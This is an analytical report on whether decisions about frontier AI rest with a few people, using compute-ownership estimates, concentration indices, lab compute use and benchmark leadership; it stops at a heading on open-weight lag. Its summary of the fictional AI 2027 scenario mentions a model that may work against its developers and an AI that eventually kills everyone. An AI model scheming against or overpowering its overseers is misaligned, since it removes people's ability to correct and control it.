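# How concentrated are decisions about frontier AI? The evidence

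## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that such a system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms produce them. Many accounts of how advanced AI could go wrong also depend on the claim that a few people within those firms, perhaps joined by a few government officials, decide which systems to train, how to use them and when to release them.

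Chesterman (2026) makes the claim in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on the global governance of AI. He writes that private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, and that the technology's chokepoints sit in a small number of firms "controlled by a handful of men". In support, he cites work on market structure and on OpenAI but makes no count of his own. He also insists that states keep formidable powers over markets, chips and the firms themselves.

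Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the handful, partly agrees with him. He told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath in February 2026 that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable with the amount of concentration of power", which he said had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). He had said much the same on American television in November 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025). In a January 2026 essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments and acknowledged that this was awkward for someone in his job to write.

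An insider's unease does not establish how concentrated the decisions are, though. Some in Silicon Valley think Amodei exaggerates the dangers of AI to help Anthropic's business, CBS News reports; he replies that his concerns are genuine. When Kamath suggested that he might be the most relevant person in the world, Amodei pushed back, according to the transcript published by The Singju Post (2026). He listed others who matter: chip makers, the firms that make the chip makers' equipment, rival developers, companies that build applications, governments and civil society. So the best-known witness for the claim has also given the main objection to it, which is that many people have a say. How much those people can change is still an open question.

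*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) imagines an American company, OpenBrain, whose newest model speeds up AI research about fiftyfold and may be working against the people who run it. OpenBrain's safety researchers want to stop using the model. Other staff answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is two months behind. An Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials must decide. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and humanity survives. Two members switching sides would have reversed that vote. In the other ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, and its AI eventually kills everyone. The scenario is a fictional forecast, developed through about 25 tabletop exercises, and is not evidence that any such committee exists today. It does show why the size of the deciding group matters. If ten people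 can make a decision with such large consequences, it is important who they are, what they know and who can overrule them.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A laboratory is a company, or a division of one, that trains frontier models. Training and running a model both require compute, the computing power of AI chips. A training run is the computation, often lasting months, that produces a model.

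A training run produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Weights are stored as a file, so they can be copied. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese agents steal OpenBrain's weights in under two hours by copying them in fragments from about 25 servers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan explain why a compute threshold defines the frontier poorly, even though compute can be counted. California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 mathematical operations. That month, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold. A given model also does better on many tasks when it has more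 time to think, so its abilities depend partly on compute used after training. It is unclear, too, whether the count should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or the part of a run that crashed and was restarted. A definition by relative capability avoids these problems, but its boundary is less precise.

A laboratory can keep a model closed by holding the weights on servers it controls, where customers pay to send requests to the model. It can then watch how people use the model, change the terms or withdraw it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the laboratory cannot take back the copies. Release means giving either kind of access to people outside the laboratory, whether to everyone or to a chosen few.

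Internal deployment is a laboratory's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it later releases the model. Outsiders easily overlook it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but the agreement covers only external deployment. The company therefore uses its strongest model for AI research without breaking its promise, and the British government doesn't find out.

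### Four things that few people may hold

The claim that power over AI is concentrated can refer to any of four things: inputs (chips and money), capability (how many organisations have a frontier model), information (who knows what the newest models can do) and authority (who is allowed to decide what happens to those models). The four often go together, so people may be tempted to measure the ones that can be counted and assume the others are similarly concentrated.

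An invented case shows how that goes wrong. Harbour, a cloud company, owns a data centre with 300,000 AI chips and rents all of them to Lantern, a laboratory with 800 staff. Harbour's engineers can see the electricity bill but not what Lantern is training. Lantern's chief executive chose the training run, and about 40 employees know how good the resulting model is. Four months later, a competitor trains an equally good model using chips from somewhere else.

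Harbour had by far the largest inputs here. Lantern led in capability for four months, until others caught up. Throughout, forty people had the information and one person had the authority to decide. Anyone who used shares of the world's compute to work out who decides would wrongly name Harbour, which made none of the decisions.

Harbour would have a little control if its contract let it end the lease at thirty days' notice. Its managers still couldn't tell Lantern what to train, but they could stop Lantern from training it there.

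### Making, blocking and influencing

A person may make a decision, be able to block it, or only influence it. The power to make or block a decision usually rests on formal authority, a right that comes from law, share ownership, a charter or a company rule. Effective influence is the ability to change a decision in practice, with or without such a right.

People often influence decisions they have no right to make. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help prepare a slowdown of AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Signing gave nobody a vote, but a government that acted on the request could have changed what every laboratory did next.

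Even the committee in *AI 2027* is subject to outside influence that a tally of formal rights would miss. The committee exists because an employee leaked the safety researchers' memo to a newspaper. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off after staff protest, and public pressure helps produce the vote to slow down.

Blocking is the hardest role to observe. A regulator who has never stopped a release may be powerless, or may be so powerful that companies drop questionable plans before she hears of them. The public record looks the same either way. Evidence that a company changed its plans, or that someone lost a dispute over them, distinguishes the two cases.

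### Five decisions

Who decides may depend on what there is to decide. Five decisions cover most of what the claim is about:

1. Starting a training run, which commits compute and money for months.
2. Using a model internally.
3. Releasing a model to people outside the laboratory.
4. Publishing its weights.
5. Pausing any of this.

The first decision, to start a training run, is becoming less distinct. OpenBrain trains one of its models almost continuously and updates the weights every day, and Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility that real models will go on learning after release. If so, starting a run becomes many smaller choices about who gets how much compute, which less senior people may make.

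Internal use needs the fewest people's consent, since no customer has to agree and no outsider has to know. Release involves customers, competitors and officials, even if they only observe it. Publishing weights is the only step on the list that nobody can undo. A very small group may make that decision, but it takes control away from them.

Pausing is different again, because a laboratory's leaders can pause only their own laboratory. In *AI 2027*, the argument against stopping is always that a rival is two months behind. If there are three laboratories at the frontier, a joint pause requires all three to agree, and if there are thirty, it requires all thirty, since any one of them can prevent it by carrying on. Adding developers therefore spreads out power over training and release but makes the whole field harder to stop. Authority could be highly concentrated inside every laboratory even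 if nobody had authority over the frontier as a whole.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

No single source bears on all of this, and some of the most exact numbers concern matters some distance from the decision itself.

| Evidence | What a reader can learn from it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership data | Who holds the chips and the money | Whether the owner chooses what runs on the chips |
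| Benchmark records (scores on standard tests) | How many companies are near the top, and how far open-weight models trail | The strength of models that no outsider has tested |
| Cost estimates | How many others could afford to copy a leading model | Whether they have the chips and staff to try |
| Company documents | Who has formal authority, including voting rights | Whether those people use it |
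| Case reports | Who made a particular decision, and over whose objection | How typical the case was |
| Testimony and petitions | How staff and investors try to change decisions | Whether the company would have acted the same way regardless |
| Disclosure records | What outsiders knew, and on what date | What the company left out |
| Records of government action | What officials have ordered or stopped | What companies did to avoid an order |

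Case reports address the question most directly, but there are few of them, and they over-represent decisions that went badly enough to attract reporters. Ownership data are plentiful but less direct, and on their own they would lead a reader to Harbour.

### What would count against it

The claim would be weaker if many independent developers were working at the frontier. The sources roughly agree on the present number. Ball and Ramakrishnan put it at five to ten American firms. In the Kamath interview, Amodei reckoned that SB 53, a California law on safety disclosure, applied to Anthropic and three or four others. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. If each of ten firms had ten people with a real part in the final choice (a generous guess), the whole group would be a hundred people. Fifty unrelated firms at the frontier would count against the claim.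 Whether developers are independent also needs checking, because five laboratories that rent from one cloud company all depend on it.

Outsiders who block decisions would also count against the claim, but only if they do so regularly. Chesterman cites American export controls on advanced chips as proof that a state can hold developers back. He also recounts that the Biden administration placed controls on the weights of certain closed models in January 2025, and that its successor declined to enforce the rule. A state still has power over developers when its controls depend on who wins an election, but a laboratory can plan around those controls.

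The faster capabilities are copied, the weaker the claim would be. The usual measure is the open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. With a lag of two weeks, a decision to withhold a model would hardly matter. A lag of several months matters more when AI progress is faster. At the start of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's AI systems make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a lag of the same length leaves competitors much further behind.

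Finally, evidence that unreleased models are widely known about would count against the claim. In AI 2027's scenario, the only people who know the full capabilities of one unreleased model are the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies. AI 2027 concludes that such secrecy leads to "little oversight over pivotal decisions made by a small group". Knowing about a model doesn't give anyone the right to stop it, but legislators, regulators and rivals can't object to a decision they haven't heard about. When outsiders learn of a model matters as much as what they learn, because once the laboratory has put it to work, they can at best influence what happens next.

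## Ownership data: who holds the computing power and the money

Ownership of AI chips is easier to measure than control over decisions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the world's total. These figures give only limited support to the claim that very few people run frontier AI, because many of the chips run other organisations' models, or software that has little to do with frontier AI, and two of the leading laboratories own hardly any hardware.

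### How Epoch AI counts the chips

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates how many each designer has sold, using the designer's revenue, average prices, and sales volumes published by companies and market analysts. It then converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The seventh version of Google's own AI chip, the TPU, can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates by this method that the industry had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

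The next step is to assign the chips to owners. This is simple when a company designs chips for its own data centres, so Epoch AI counts all TPUs as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's. It puts Huawei's chips in a single category for China.

Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, but estimating who owns them takes more guesswork because Nvidia rarely discloses what each customer buys. It does tell investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the hyperscalers using estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia, then adjusts the result. For 2025, it attributes 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% to Oracle. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11% the year before. Epoch AI raised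 the figure because an unchanged share would have meant that Meta was devoting a shrinking part of its capital spending to Nvidia chips, which seemed unlikely during an AI building boom.

Large buyers also get discounts, so Epoch AI increases their chip counts slightly. If hyperscalers are half the market and pay 10% less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys about 6% more chips than the average dollar.

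The 71% is therefore a careful estimate with some judgement in it, and Epoch AI's own publications vary. Epoch AI gave the five companies about two-thirds in its newsletter, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The gaps in coverage have different effects:

- About a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to owners whom Epoch AI can't fully list. Many are probably "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. Microsoft rents some compute from neoclouds and rents it out again, so the hyperscalers control somewhat more than they own.
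- Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, without smuggled chips. A later Epoch AI estimate is that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. That would add between 1.5 and 8 percentage points to China's share, mostly at the expense of smaller owners elsewhere.
- Sales figures include chips that are still on their way to a data centre. They leave out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, which Epoch AI says those companies make in far smaller numbers than Google and Amazon make theirs.
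- Peak speed is an imperfect measure of usefulness. Chips also differ in memory and software, which affects running a model more than training one.

None of these gaps would make the hyperscalers minor owners, but the age of the data is a bigger problem. Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its ownership figures because it had not finalised the data. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, the world's compute capacity has since been growing about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, by the end of 2026 most of the world's AI compute will be in chips that the 71% figure doesn't cover. The distribution may be changing too, since TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

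### Two measures of concentration

One standard measure of how concentrated a market is, the concentration ratio, is the combined share of the largest few firms. The five largest owners of AI compute hold 71% of it, and the largest alone holds 25%. The ratio is easy to understand, but the five-firm figure would be the same whether the five owned equal amounts or one of them owned almost all of the 71%.

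The Herfindahl-Hirschman index deals with this by squaring each owner's share before adding them up:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares in percentages, the index ranges from nearly zero, for very many tiny owners, to 10,000, for a single owner. Squaring the shares makes large ones count for more. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) lists Epoch AI's estimates of each hyperscaler's holdings. Those estimates and Epoch AI's own figures for CoreWeave (the largest neocloud) and xAI (Elon Musk's laboratory, now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI) are enough to calculate the index.

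| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.25% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.75% | 8 |
| These seven together | 15.65 | 78.25% | 1,265 |

Chinese companies and unlisted owners hold the remaining 22%. If they are all small, they add almost nothing to the index. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so the 22% would be most concentrated if five companies of about CoreWeave's size held it, which would add about 90. The index is therefore between 1,265 and roughly 1,355.

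Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same result, which here is seven or eight. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, so the ownership of AI compute is well below that threshold. Google alone accounts for almost half of the index.

Seven or eight equal owners is still a small number, but it's larger than the number of laboratories usually placed at the frontier, and some of the biggest owners aren't among those laboratories.

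### The laboratories use less than half

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) examined who uses AI compute rather than who owns it. It estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. Epoch AI warned that these estimates were more tentative than its usual work.

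OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company has disclosed its computing capacity in terms of electrical power. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into a number of chips.

1. Work out what the 1.9 gigawatts covers. A data centre uses electricity for cooling as well as computing, and OpenAI did not specify which it had counted. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the figure covers computing equipment alone. After allowing for the other possibility, for rounding and for errors in the figure itself, its central estimate is 1,950 megawatts of computing equipment.
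2. Work out which chips use that power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling at the time, with a delay of some months for installation.
3. Convert power into chips. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt supports roughly 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but is worth 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s comes to about 1,210 H100-equivalents.
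4. Multiply. OpenAI's mixture of old and new chips averages a little under 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which gives 1.74 million in total. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true figure lies between 1.25 million and 2.19 million.

OpenAI's spending provides a check on the power-based estimate. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which at the rental prices of the time would pay for about 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The agreement between the two methods is encouraging because they use different evidence. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100-equivalents and the power method gives 384,000.

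OpenAI's share also depends on how many of the 20 million chips sold were running. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running and OpenAI used 11% of them. If it takes two quarters, the number falls to 12 million and OpenAI's share rises to about 14%.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) followed in September with estimates for all five laboratories, again for the end of 2025.

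| Laboratory | Millions of H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceXAI |

The central estimates total 6.1 million chips, or 38% of the 16 million probably in operation. The five largest owners hold almost twice that share. With a two-quarter delay, the same 6.1 million would be just over half of working compute, so the share is probably, but not certainly, under half.

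Some of the ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind's is the widest because Google does not publish how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. The estimate for Anthropic relies heavily on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors how much capacity Anthropic had, so Epoch AI allows a larger margin of error. Epoch AI also points out that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, already had about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

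More than half the world's AI compute was probably outside the top five laboratories. Much of it probably runs less advanced language models, open-weight models, image and video generators, and the recommendation systems that choose what people see on Instagram. This weakens the claim that the leading laboratories have exclusive control of the means of making frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling, and a newcomer with enough money could, in principle, rent the compute it needed.

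### Owning, using and deciding

Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, is a real case like the invented one in which Harbour rents a data centre to Lantern. Epoch AI lists Musk's company SpaceXAI as its owner and Anthropic as its user. SpaceXAI built the site to train its own models, then agreed in 2026 to rent all of it and part of a second site to Anthropic, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. An ownership table still lists the chips under SpaceXAI, although Anthropic now decides what to run on them.

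The line between using compute and controlling it is less clear when a cloud company runs a laboratory's model for its own customers. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. For years OpenAI received 20% of the revenue, but it may not have been able to move the chips serving those customers to research, since Microsoft operated them. Epoch AI therefore leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total. It does count the chips that cloud companies use to serve Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for them and books all of the revenue. According to Epoch AI, whether such chips are counted could change each laboratory's estimate by roughly 10 to 25%.

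Even when a laboratory fully controls its chips, it uses most of them for something other than training its next model. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development and the other half for serving users. In 2024, it used most of its research compute for experiments and smaller tests rather than final training runs. A decision to train a frontier model can therefore involve a small fraction of one laboratory's chips, and all of that laboratory's chips are a small fraction of the world's.

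### Could two laboratories take the rest?

The laboratories' share may not stay this low. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI used these rates for what it called a naive illustration. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute, that they quadruple their compute every year and that the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

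share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

This gives 27% after one year, 36% after two and 47% after three. The share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in just under five.

The formula cannot hold for long after that, because it passes 100% during the sixth year. Epoch AI expects obstacles earlier. Other customers have reserved much of the world's compute under long contracts, so the two laboratories would have to buy them out, as Anthropic did at Colossus. Prices also rise with demand, and the hourly cost of renting an AI chip had already risen by about 30% in 2026 when Epoch AI wrote.

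Once the laboratories use nearly all the available computing power, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry adds chips. Quadrupling it each year from then on would require the industry to more than double its capital spending annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

The projection also depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's more recent figure, and the laboratories still quadruple theirs each year, their share doubles in about a year and seven months. If the laboratories slow to threefold growth, their share takes almost five years to double. A chip shortage could lead to either result, depending on who gets the chips.

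By this measure, concentration could increase greatly within a few years without any merger or change of ownership. Amazon and Microsoft would still own their data centres but would rent much more of the space to two customers.

### The money

Spending on this scale limits who can own the computing power. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, expected the five hyperscalers to spend more than $690 billion on capital expenditure in their 2026 financial years. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's forecast for the year's AI spending rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. The $50 billion is about 7% of FactSet's total for the hyperscalers.

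Even these companies are running short of spare cash. According to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, Epoch AI found that capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. If both trends held, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left over after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion over a year, although its operations brought in more. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion by selling shares.

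Outside finance adds more people who could slow the expansion. A company that builds from its own profits mostly needs its executives and board to agree, while one that borrows also needs lenders who expect to be repaid. Lenders who lose confidence can make every laboratory's next data centre more expensive, but they don't choose among training runs.

The laboratories depend on outside money even more directly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter in early 2026, fast enough to pay for much larger contracts. Still, the largest projects involve financiers. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, the chip company Broadcom joined the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone in a plan to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. That is over ten times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The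 first $35 billion was to provide Anthropic with one gigawatt.

Such agreements can come with conditions that make it harder to hold back a model, even if the supplier has no vote on releases. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027* reports that Anthropic's use of the new capacity depends on its continued commercial performance. Anthropic's leaders could delay a profitable model for safety reasons without asking Broadcom or Google, but if revenue fell as a result, the company might lose chips it was counting on for the next model.

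### Landlords, investors and rivals

The cloud companies supply AI developers, invest in them and compete with them. Google rents chips to Anthropic, has invested in it, sells its Claude models to cloud customers and competes with it through Google DeepMind. Amazon also invests in Anthropic, supplies it and develops competing models, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, considers access to frontier models the main advantage that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have over other cloud companies.

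Laboratories that depend on the same supplier are less independent of one another than they appear. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that customers can choose among several models that all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier. Google is such a supplier. When its leaders decide how to divide its TPUs, they affect both DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the five best-supplied laboratories.

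Cloud companies also depend on the laboratories. OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer, and Anthropic is by far the largest outside user of Amazon's Trainium chips. A cloud company that cut off either laboratory would lose a large part of its AI business and might have trouble finding other customers for the capacity. OpenAI has added Amazon and Google to its existing suppliers, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic has added CoreWeave and SpaceXAI to Amazon and Google. Having several suppliers lets a laboratory survive a dispute with one of them. But it can't easily replace a supplier in the middle of a training run, because the run needs a very large number of chips working together in one place, and the laboratory's engineers may have written software for one supplier's chip design.

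Cloud dependence therefore gives a few outside executives influence, especially over timing and cost. The evidence for broader influence is weaker. Contracts and chip counts show that Google could hamper Anthropic's work and would lose money by doing so, but not that Google chooses what Anthropic trains.

### The chip makers

Chip design is more concentrated than ownership of computing power. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic based on H100-equivalents, gives Nvidia 65.5% of the AI compute that five leading chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google had about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and Huawei 3%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for these shipments is about 4,820, close to that of a market split equally between two companies. It covers one quarter's shipments rather than all installed compute, so it isn't strictly comparable with the index for owners, but the difference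 between the two indexes is too large to be explained by this mismatch.

Cloud companies are trying to escape this dependence by designing their own chips, and Google has largely succeeded, with TPUs making up roughly three-quarters of its compute. Their dependence on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is harder to escape. TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips and most of those meant to replace them, including Microsoft's new Maia 200, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. TSMC in turn relies on the Dutch firm ASML for the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. ASML is the only company that sells these machines, so the index for them is at its maximum of 10,000.

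People who don't run AI laboratories control the most concentrated parts of the industry. Nvidia's executives can decide which customers get scarce chips first. A long stoppage at TSMC would hold back almost every laboratory outside China, and governments can exploit the same dependence on a few suppliers by restricting exports. All of this affects how much compute laboratories get and when, but within those limits the people who run them still choose what to train, how to test it and whether to release it.

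### The same chips, a different decision

Ownership data don't show what a company uses its chips for, so a decision to move them to frontier AI leaves its share unchanged. Meta, for example, owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Outside analysts thought that in the middle of that year about half of its chips were used for frontier AI and half for choosing posts and advertisements. Then Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the company through shares with extra votes, made frontier AI a priority. He recruited top researchers with enormous pay packages and promised them as much compute as any competitor had. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Meta's chip use has since shifted well towards frontier AI, but can't say how far.

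## Benchmark records: how many companies lead, and how far behind open models are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set every record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a running comparison of AI models, from March 2023 to September 2026. Meta set none, despite its many chips. The index is based on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. Ownership data don't settle how many companies can build a frontier model or how soon everyone else can download one as good, but benchmark results provide evidence on both.

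### Many tests, one score

No single benchmark can compare GPT-4 with a model from 2026. If a test is easy enough for GPT-4 to get some answers right, the newer model gets nearly all of them right. If it challenges the newer model, GPT-4 scores close to zero. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets round this by putting the results of many tests on one scale, much as exam boards compare candidates who sat different papers. The method assumes that a model's score depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a number a for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

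expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.2, a model five points stronger should score 73%, one ten points stronger 88%, and one twenty points stronger 98%. Near the top of that curve, a further gain in capability barely changes the score, so the ranking of the newest models depends mostly on the harder tests.

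Epoch AI sets the scale's arbitrary units by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model of June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. It calculates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress at the frontier.

By mid-2026 the index drew on more than 50 benchmarks and covered 168 models, according to Epoch AI. Some results come from Epoch AI's own tests and others from the developers, who benefit from high scores. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, so old scores shift slightly between editions.

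### Twenty records, three companies

In Epoch AI's data to mid-August 2026, 18 models each scored higher than any model before them, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI made 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google two. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and then OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set new records in September. Fable 5.1 scores 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In late October, Astra was still tied for the top score with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

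| Company | Records, March 2023 to September 2026 | Days in the lead | Share of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 | about 1,040 | 80% |
| Anthropic | 4 | about 210 | 16% |
| Google | 2 | about 45 | 3% |

Models that a company released on the same day count as one record here, and Opus 5.5's tie is left out. Without those two rules, the total is 26, with 19 for OpenAI, five for Anthropic and two for Google.

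The leading model changes quickly. GPT-4 led for 352 days, but the models that followed it led for a median of about seven weeks, and Epoch AI finds that none of them lasted a hundred days. Companies have kept the lead longer, for a median of twelve weeks since GPT-4, because OpenAI often surpassed its own leading model. It led from April to November 2025 with four successive models, and from December 2025 to June 2026 with four more.

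The lead had passed from one company to another ten times by the end of September. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, later counted 12 changes and put the record at 174 points.

Many of these leads are tiny. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new record, even one well inside the margin of error. In one edition of the index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro beat Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points. In a later edition, Fable 5 was ahead by 0.8 points, with a 90% interval more than six points wide. The May 2026 edition would give Google a third record, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but later recalculations removed it.

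OpenAI's total of 14 records also includes five from its "pro" versions, which use more computing on each answer. Leaving those versions out would lower the total but wouldn't change which company led at any time.

### The developers just behind

At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, score gaps can be roughly converted into time. In mid-August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with a score of 162.5. Only OpenAI was within three months' progress of it. Moonshot, Google, Alibaba and xAI were within six months, and another four developers were within a year. Including Anthropic, that makes ten developers, far fewer than the fifty independent ones that would have counted against the claim of concentration.

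The table shows the best model from each developer, outside the leading three, that released a scored model in 2026. The last column is the time between the release of the first record-setting model to reach that model's score and the developer's release.

| Developer | Country | Best model scored by mid-August 2026 | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
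| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 4.9 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 6.2 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.0 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 6.9 |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 9.8 |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 14.1 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 16.3 |

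Xiaomi also develops large models, but Epoch AI's data had no score for it. Mistral was the only European developer with a score from 2026, and its model scored about the same as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024.

The order within this group depends on the tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own index, also had Anthropic and OpenAI in front in early September, but it ranked Meta third. Three weeks earlier, Meta was eighth on Epoch AI's index, about six points behind the leaders and within about two points of four competitors. A difference that small is weak evidence of which company is better at building models.

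Google moved between the two groups during the year. It had ended 2025 with more AI compute than any other company, but in mid-August its best score was 157.1, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, slightly below Kimi K3, a model from a Chinese start-up. By late October its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored 166, the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. A company with enough chips and money can evidently fall behind for half a year and recover. No other company in the table has yet made the same jump to the top.

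The leading companies are also all subject to the same government. Epoch AI found that every model to set the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

### Measuring the open-weight lag

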